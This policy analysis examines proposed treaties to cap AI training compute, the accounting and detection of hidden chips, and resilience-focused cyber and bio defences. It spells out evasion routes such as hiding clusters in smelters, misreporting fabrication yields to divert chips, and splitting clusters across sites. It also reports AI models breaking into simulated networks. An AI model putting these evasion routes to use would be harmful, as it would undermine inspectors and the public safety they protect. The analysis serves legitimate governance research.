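*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting training runs that exceed a set amount of computation. It cites limits from other regulatory proposals, such as 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster. It suggests that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, using tests of how much computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Regulators could respond to a breach by fining the data centre, seizing its chips or shutting down the cluster.

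The two example figures are poorly matched. If only clusters larger than 10^20 FLOP per second had to register, an unregistered cluster of about 101,000 H100s, running at 40% utilisation, could break the training cap of 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes an agency set up by the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories, and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Chips report their computation directly to the agency, which agrees binding limits with its members and can lower those limits as algorithms improve. Export controls restrict other countries' access to high-end hardware. The agency would learn a lot about declared chips from these reports, but it would not learn about a chip that someone had hidden before the system began.

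The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of any existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would have banned training DeepSeek V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and required approval for Covenant-72B.

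Under the draft, any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Countries have 120 days to find and register these clusters. After that, they must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

This cluster limit fits the cap much better. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. But 21 rooms with 16 chips each hold 336 H100s, which could reach it in 90 days at 40% utilisation, ignoring losses from training across separate sites. The draft formally closes this gap by treating chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to discover that the rooms were being used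 together. The draft also counts chips as one cluster if the connection between them exceeds 25 gigabits per second, but Google has trained a model across four regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

A country that suspects a breach notifies the other country, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The treaty's Executive Council can then order a challenge inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. The draft allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb the data centre.

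The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can order an inspection only if both agree, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The draft also lets any member act on credible evidence without waiting for the Council. But a government whose request for an inspection failed would have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and force while still unsure what was in the building.

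### A lower cap needs finer accounting

A cap is only as effective as governments' ability to account for the chips that could be used to break it. The table assumes 40% utilisation and a world stock of 20 million H100e, roughly the amount Epoch AI estimates companies sold between 2022 and 2025.

| Cap on a training run | H100s that reach it in 90 days | Share of the world stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.0016% |
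| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 0.016% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 0.16% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 1.6% |

If 1% of the stock (200,000 H100e) is missing, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That is less than a cap of 10^27 but 600 times a cap of 10^24. To rule out a 90-day breach of the lower cap, governments would have to account for all but one chip in 60,000. A violator willing to take a year would need only about 80 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP.

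This is a worst case because it assumes that one actor holds all the missing chips. That assumption is reasonable for the lowest cap, though. Chinese buyers have typically ordered 200 or 300 smuggled chips at a time, so two orders would be enough.

Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably moved between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI's median estimate, about 3% of the world stock, falls within that range. Sales records for these chips end with a front company in another country, so the Chinese authorities would have to find many of them without a reliable list. The draft lets governments buy the chips or move them to a monitored site where the owners can keep using them remotely. This gives a university with smuggled servers some reason to report them.

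How much the accounting gap matters depends on what a breach would make possible. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. A cheat with 325 H100s would therefore break the treaty without producing anything close to the best models already in use. Extrapolation from Epoch AI's figures puts the largest training runs of late 2026 at around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which 200,000 H100e would need two years to match. If the danger begins only beyond that level, inspectors could miss thousands of chips and still prevent the worst outcome.

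Better algorithms reduce this margin. Scher and colleagues point out that if the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year, the size of cluster that governments must monitor falls just as fast. A limit of 16 H100e would have to drop below two after two years and below one after three, when it would start to cover single chips. The draft therefore also bans research that makes training much more efficient. But a few researchers with ordinary computers can do some of this work in secret, so the ban may be harder to verify than the cap.

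### What nuclear inspectors count

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. By analogy, the significant quantity of chips under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be 325 H100s, if the aim is to rule out a 90-day run.

"Material unaccounted for" is the difference between the amount the records imply and the amount inspectors find. Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 registered chips, receives 200,000 and destroys 50,000. It should have 1,150,000. If inspectors find 1,149,000, 1,000 chips are unaccounted for, or about three significant quantities.

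Chips are easier to account for than much nuclear material. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% makes it impossible to rule out a loss of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if everyone is honest. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so a full count has no such error, though random sampling of registered chips gives only an estimate. To stop owners from writing off hidden chips as broken, the draft counts every broken chip as working until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed.

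Hidden chips also become less useful with age, since most wear out within a few years. A hidden supply of plutonium-239, by contrast, is a permanent problem because its half-life is about 24,000 years.

In other respects, the comparison with nuclear material makes chips look easier to control than they are. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the significant quantity of chips depends on the cap, the length of the run and the state of algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that quantity would fall from 325 H100s to 36 in two years. Inspectors can also find particles of enriched uranium by wiping surfaces long after the equipment has gone, but a chip in storage gives off nothing they could detect, and they can't tell from an empty server room what the servers were used for.

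The number of sites also differs. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Universities, banks and start-ups may each own more than 16 H100e, so the draft would move their chips into fewer facilities.

### Finding undeclared chips

Accounting can show how many chips are missing but not where they are. The table gives Scher and colleagues' judgements of how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes, and their schedule for bringing those clusters under monitoring. The times in the second column assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation. This report's usual assumptions would make them 2.5 times as long.

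| Cluster size in H100e | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Under monitoring by | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Probably difficult |

These are informed guesses rather than measured detection rates, and the schedule doesn't quite match the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to register even the smallest clusters. The draft's complaint procedure is also too slow for large sites, so governments have to find them before they start operating. A host could take five days to explain itself and another day to admit inspectors, and by then 10,000 hidden H100s would have broken the cap several times over.

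The search would begin with production and sales records. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can make most current AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. Because the amount of memory per chip is known, investigators can check the chipmakers' records against the memory makers'. Server manufacturers and distributors can say who bought what. Even secret government projects have probably bought most of their chips from suppliers who kept records, but those records can't show where resellers sent the chips.

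Power use can reveal a large site. At New Carlisle's ratio of 1.6 kilowatts per H100e, 10,000 chips draw about 16 megawatts and need a substation. Satellites can detect the substation, the cooling equipment and the waste heat. A government could hide the chips inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit all smelters. Inspectors could also look for construction work, since burying a large power line takes a long time and satellites would detect the digging. These methods are much less useful for finding 325 H100s, which draw half a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

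Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Power monitoring alone can't distinguish training from a climate simulation, for example. Suppose one of 1,000 sites that use a lot of power conceals a data centre, and a test catches it 90% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. The test would flag about 51 sites, at most one of them correctly. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections per country per year, so inspecting them all could take two and a half years. Inspectors would need other evidence to decide where to go first.

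Intelligence agencies can supply some of the information about hidden chips by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and watching the black market. Scher and colleagues think agencies can probably locate sites as small as the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips. There is a nuclear precedent for using such intelligence. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after member governments shared intelligence about undeclared plutonium.

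People who work at a hidden site may also report it. The draft offers them asylum and cancels confidentiality agreements that would keep them quiet. If 200 people know about a site and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%, so small sites are harder to discover in this way too. The chance is also 18% if 200 people know but the government has chosen them so carefully that each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting the site.

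### When independent checks fail together

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices, one kind to read the data passing between chips and another to measure things like power use. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff.

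If each of six independent layers has a 50% chance of detecting a hidden site within a year, the site escapes all six only 1.6% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that the host government has found a single deception that defeats every layer, the site goes undetected at least 20% of the time, however good the layers are otherwise. A seventh layer lowers that 20% minimum only if the same deception doesn't defeat it too.

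A government that runs the hidden site itself can falsify the electricity records, choose which employees inspectors may interview and threaten the families of potential whistleblowers. It has less control over foreign satellites and spies. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three layers that rely on people would be, and they regard satellite images as a less robust supplement.

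One unmonitored chip factory could defeat all three layers that rely on technology. Sensors and data readers can monitor only chips that inspectors already know about. To find hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, and building chips and servers that block forbidden work. Both methods have to start when the chips are made, so they do little about older chips that nobody has tracked.

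A violator will also look for the easiest way to cheat. If inspectors have a 99% chance of catching a forbidden run in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful government will build a hidden one. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest part of the system. Spending more on monitoring declared sites would hardly raise that chance.

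Their methods also cover only large projects, which they define as those using thousands of high-end chips for several months. This scope suits a cap of about 10^25 FLOP, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would require governments to find projects a tenth as large.

### Factories outside the regime

A hidden factory can replace hidden chips as they wear out. If a country secretly made 1,000 H100e a month, it would pass the significant quantity for a 10^24 FLOP cap in ten days. After a year it would have 12,000, which could perform 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

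Building such a factory in secret would be very difficult, because the most advanced plants need lithography machines that only ASML makes, as well as special memory, packaging equipment and a large, experienced workforce. Diverting chips from a factory that inspectors already know about would be easier. Factories print chips on silicon discs called wafers, and many of the chips turn out faulty. If a plant processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 large AI chips on each, and half of the chips work, the owner could report that only 49% work and divert 6,000 good chips a month, or 18 significant quantities. To detect this, inspectors would have to count the rejected chips as well as the good ones, and compare the total with the number of wafers.

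The draft requires this kind of monitoring from fabrication to installation, and halts AI chip production where such monitoring isn't possible. The Executive Council can also limit each year's output. The draft is stricter about manufacturing equipment than about chips, because a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. Members may generally sell chips to one another, but selling the equipment requires the consent of both the United States and China. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

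A government that has decided to break with the treaty may not surrender anything. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A country with its own chip factories would be harder to stop, because export controls would slow it down without cutting off its supply.

China is the most important case because it already makes some AI chips through a domestic supply chain. Inspectors could watch its known factories if it joined the treaty. Otherwise, other countries could account for all their own chips and still not know how many China was adding. Scher and colleagues regard China and the United States as essential members because they are the two leading powers and host most frontier AI development. The draft allows military strikes on non-members, but threatening to bomb factories in China would be extremely dangerous because it has nuclear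 weapons, and its government might not believe the threat. Members might then abandon the cap rather than let China overtake them.

More countries may eventually be able to make advanced chips. Ansari warns that the few companies that control chipmaking may lose that control before monitoring hardware is ready, since the hardware that treaties need most is also the least developed. A treaty that started soon could take advantage of the small number of factories but would have to use mostly human inspectors. Baker and colleagues doubt that any treaty could hold chips or AI capabilities below a fixed level indefinitely. They would use verification to learn what the newest models can do, so that governments have time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

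## Relying on defences when chips have already spread

Registries, licences and treaties are meant to keep computing power away from dangerous people. Some researchers think safety shouldn't depend on these controls working. Smugglers will get some chips past any control, and developers publish models that anyone with a server or two can run. These researchers would put more effort into making attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from.

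Such defences work whether or not anyone has noticed that chips are missing. Being able to restore its computers within a day protects a hospital equally well against an attacker with smuggled chips and one who bought them legally. The number of chips still matters because it limits how often an attacker can try. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran long attempts to break into a simulated company network. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, an attempt cost about $46, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If the full $46 paid for H100s at $2 an hour, each attempt took 23 chip-hours, so an attacker with 1,000 diverted H100s could make about 1,000 attempts a day.

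### Non-proliferation and resilience

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for defences in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call non-proliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undo it, and the damage would be greatest where nobody had prepared other defences. Resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, spreads defences across society, so no single failure removes them all.

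Kapoor and Narayanan's argument assumes that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, since the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the frontier within months. The scarcity of advanced chips partly counters this, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading a finished model. Kapoor and Narayanan accept chip export controls as a modest measure and doubt only that the controls can keep a capability from becoming widely available. They think governments would need to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones to do that, with tighter rules as capabilities advanced.

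They also assume that defenders can gain as much from new tools as attackers do. Their example is the fuzzer, a program that searches for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download one, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than an intruder does. The early internet is a less encouraging example, because for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

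The weakest assumption behind relying on defences is that governments will coordinate and fund them. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say the US government is bad at this. Thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies must act to build resilience, whereas a single agency can impose an export control.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that terrorists would attempt them and that society isn't ready. But she disagrees that permanent non-proliferation is the only answer, because the cost of reproducing any given capability falls quickly after someone first achieves it. She compares this to the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until the traces in the soil made anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

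Toner therefore separates frontier targets, which concern whoever has the most advanced systems, from fixed-capability targets, such as keeping novices from engineering smallpox. Chip controls suit frontier targets because the most advanced systems need enormous clusters. But they can't stop someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement, which may soon be enough to engineer a pathogen.

For fixed capabilities, Toner proposes making the most of the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between knowing what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and their being able to do it. Better forecasts make the buffer start sooner, and delays in releasing models make it end later. Toner doesn't promise that it will be long enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she isn't optimistic about society's chances.

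*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for how to use that time. It assumes that a capability exists and has spread, and describes ways to reduce the harm at three later points. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier, defence stops the use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage when it does succeed. If terrorists use AI to attack a power grid, for example, avoidance could include agreements to prosecute them across borders. Defence could include using AI to find and fix flaws in the grid's software, and remedy could include backup generators for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

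Because these measures act one after another, their effects multiply. If avoidance prevented half of all attempted attacks, defence blocked 80% of the rest and remedy halved the damage from those that succeeded, 5% of the original harm would remain. If a second shipment of smuggled chips doubled the number of attempts, the remaining harm would rise to 10% of what the first shipment alone would cause without these measures.

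The framework helps people find measures but isn't evidence that any of them work, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about the merits of their examples. They also point out that adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### Why large developers reach new capabilities first

Defenders have time to prepare only if someone responsible discovers a dangerous capability before attackers have it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this will often happen. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Many more people could then afford such a classifier (the "access effect"), but anyone who still spent $1,000 got a better one (the "performance effect"). Large developers can therefore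 advance the frontier while small ones catch up to where it used to be.

The simplest version of the model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better methods and nobody uses an AI model they didn't train. In practice, the largest developers keep raising their spending and keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens their lead. That lead can end overnight if a model's weights are published or stolen. It also shrinks when there is little left to improve. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra computing power has given hardly any advantage in that task since.

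With constant compute, the time a smaller holder needs to reach the leader's present level is:

Delay in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ holder's compute) ÷ ln(yearly improvement in efficiency)

A holder with one thirtieth of the leader's compute needs about 3.1 years to match the leader's current capabilities if efficiency improves threefold a year, 1.9 years if sixfold and 1.2 years if sixteenfold. Threefold is close to the usual estimate for language models, and sixteenfold is about three times the top of the estimated range. The table compares chip stocks with a leader whose largest run uses 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the extrapolated figure for late 2026.

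| Holder's H100e, used for 90 days | Share of the leader's compute | Delay at threefold | At sixfold | At sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 660,000 | 2/5 | 10 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 54,000 | 1/30 | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1/1,600 | 6.7 years | 4.1 years | 2.7 years |

At threefold annual progress, tripling a stock of chips lets the holder reach a given level one year sooner, whether the stock grows from 1,000 to 3,000 or from 100,000 to 300,000. A modest leak therefore shortens the delay for someone who trains their own models, but doesn't end it. If the leader's compute keeps growing fivefold a year, then by the time the holder of 54,000 chips reaches today's level, the leader will be using more than 4,000 times as much computation.

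Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss some dangerous abilities in testing and learn of them only after many people have access to the model. In that case, defenders have a shorter lead or none, even though the developer had the capability first.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models have caught up much faster than the formula suggests. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier analysis put the gap at three months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions, which developers can't study in advance.

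The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. AISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. It matched a model from four months earlier on short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. Since the two organisations used different tests and models, we can't tell from their figures whether the gap has widened again.

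One reason for the short lag is that followers need far less compute than the leader. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and released it in January 2026. In Epoch AI's data, it scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which had come out less than seven months earlier and had used about 86 times as much compute. At threefold yearly progress, closing that gap should take four years. The comparison overstates how much less compute followers need, because Grok 4's compute is a speculative estimate and GPT-5 scored higher than either model with far less than Grok 4 used. Even so, 1,900 H100s could have supplied Kimi K2.5's training compute in 90 days, and the Hao Global smuggling case alone involved 1,776 chips.

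Followers can also learn from the leaders through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This gives them some of the benefit of the better model's training without paying for it. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3, released in July 2026. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to export-controlled Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If he is right, Moonshot benefited from failures to control both chips and models.

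Distillation might also explain why the lag is longer for hacking. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so anyone copying the public version's answers would collect few examples of such attacks. Kimi K3's results fit this explanation, although nobody has tested it directly. On 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 averaged 32%, against 76% for the leading US models with their safeguards off. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the US models did so for 20 of the flaws.

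An average lag can give defenders too much confidence, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Kimi K3 completed it in July, in one of ten attempts. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still places it well below the frontier, and the best closed models succeed in six or seven attempts out of ten. But if Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A large stock of diverted chips makes repeated attempts easier, although the early failures might alert someone if the target were a real company.

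### Spending the lead on cyber defence

Cyber defence is the most promising use of the lead. A software maker with early access can find a flaw in its own code and send customers a fix before a comparable open-weight model comes out.

Customers then have to install the fix. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems get it every two months, 25% are still exposed after four months and 9% after seven. Four and seven months are the two ends of AISI's range, so the three extra months would cut the number of exposed systems by almost two-thirds. Machines that nobody can update would stay exposed however long the lead was.

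The capabilities defenders must prepare for have grown quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) described a test on a better-protected simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168. If open-weight models followed at their usual lag, one with similar capabilities would be available for download within months. AISI cautions that the lag it has measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps.

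The test also omitted much of what protects a real company. It had no human defenders, an important set of Windows protections was off, and a mistake in the network setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

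Some evidence suggests that defenders are using the time. AI companies have set up defensive programmes such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, which Kapoor and Narayanan call important but insufficient. They worry more about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often can't defend themselves even now. Open-weight models help defenders too. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used them in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

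Other signs are less encouraging. The NCSC had to repeat its advice in December, eight months after the April jump in capability. It told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, keep tested backups and take offline any systems they can't patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh acknowledged none of this advice was new. By then, separate AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These events don't measure how many flaws defenders have fixed, but they suggest that the slow part is getting organisations to act on what they already know.

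### Biology and other hard cases

In biology, a better model may not give defenders much of an advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. A defender also has to manufacture a treatment, test it and get it to patients, which takes time even with the best model.

Large developers may not be the first to reach dangerous capabilities. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. One H100 could do that much computation in three days. If a specialised model of that size became dangerous, no realistic control on chips would stop anyone from training it.

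Kapoor and Narayanan note that attackers have to obtain materials, get access to equipment and learn laboratory skills that are hard to pick up from text. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and at troubleshooting laboratory work. Models might therefore help attackers learn those skills, but they don't supply the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can therefore protect the public by checking whether customers are requesting parts of a dangerous pathogen, whatever model those customers used.

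Some biological defences take much longer than others to put in place. A DNA company might introduce screening within months, and a government can stockpile masks fairly quickly. Toner also recommends antiviral drugs that work against many viruses and the capacity to scale up vaccine production rapidly, which could take years. If the drugs take five years and the models arrive in one, people would face the models without the drugs for four years. In 2025, Toner thought the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. AISI warns against using its cyber figures to estimate the buffer's length in other fields.

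Outside defences offer little protection when a government turns AI against its own population. The victims can't choose their own police or replace the surveillance system, and the people who would have to build the defences work for that government. Resilience is therefore a poor substitute for keeping chips away from such a government, which may be one of the few things outsiders can do.

The approach also works badly if the danger comes from AI systems that nobody can control. Toner excludes this case from her argument because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues add that developers couldn't safely use such systems for defence, and that careful developers might lose their lead by slowing down.

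### When one success is enough

Advocates of restriction can accept everything Kapoor and Narayanan say about cyber defence and still want to limit access. A bank can survive many small frauds, but a single engineered pandemic could kill millions. For harms on this scale, the average result of an attack matters less than the chance that at least one succeeds. The table assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently.

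| Chance that each attempt succeeds | With 100 attempts | With 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |

Better defences reduce the chance that each attempt succeeds, and restrictions reduce the number of people able to try. In this example, reducing either one tenfold cuts the risk of disaster from 63% to 10%, and reducing both cuts it to 1%. Someone who thinks defences can't push the chance of success below 1% per attempt has good reason to insist on restrictions.

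A temporary delay also has value. If a dangerous model becomes widely available in 2029 instead of 2028, people get an extra year without attacks that use it, even if nobody prepares. They may also have better treatments or a less hostile government by then. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that giving defenders more time can help, and Toner supports delaying open releases of new capabilities. They mostly object to attempts to make the delay permanent.

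Restrictions also hinder legitimate work. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing virology knowledge from a model, which might impede a terrorist but also a student or a scientist working on a treatment. This harm continues for as long as the restriction lasts, so a short delay with a definite purpose is easier to justify.

Heim has long seen control over compute as a way to buy years of time. In Wiblin's interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim and Wiblin conclude that lasting protection would probably require governments to keep better AI than criminals have and to use it for defence. The opposing systems might have to fight too fast for people to take part in the decisions. Both men found this more terrifying than reassuring, which is a reason to value the extra time.

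### Using chip controls to buy time

A regime that combined chip controls with defences would use the controls to delay dangerous capabilities and set deadlines for the defences. It would start with pre-release tests of the largest developers' models. If a model could break into well-protected networks, its developer would tell the government and give software makers and hospitals access first. The developer would release the model generally once the most important systems had fixes.

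Chip controls would matter most for developers close to the frontier who intend to publish their weights. The formula implies that halving such a developer's compute delays it by about seven and a half months if progress is threefold a year, and by three months if it is sixteenfold. The actual delay could be much shorter, since Kimi K2.5 needed so little compute. A chip shortage would probably slow the many experiments that precede such a training run more than the run itself. Once the weights were public, controls could limit how many copies an attacker ran but could not prevent the attacker from obtaining the model.

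The deadlines should depend on how long each defence takes. If open-weight models are likely to match a new hacking ability in four months, the fixes have to reach most systems within that time. A defence that takes three years has to begin based on a forecast, long before any model passes a test. Where attackers have a lasting advantage, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the capability itself. A developer could then keep the weights private and offer the model only to researchers it has vetted.

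If investigators found that diverted chips had given a group three times as much compute as they thought, they would expect it to train a model at today's frontier level a year sooner, assuming the compute needed to do so falls threefold each year. They would then bring the deadlines for defences forward.

The arrangement fails if governments do not use the delay to prepare. To make inaction harder, they could publish how many hospitals and power companies had installed the necessary fixes by each deadline. They would also have to settle awkward legal questions in advance. Pilz and colleagues note that defensive AI may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for human approval, and that protecting people from manipulation could mean monitoring their private messages.
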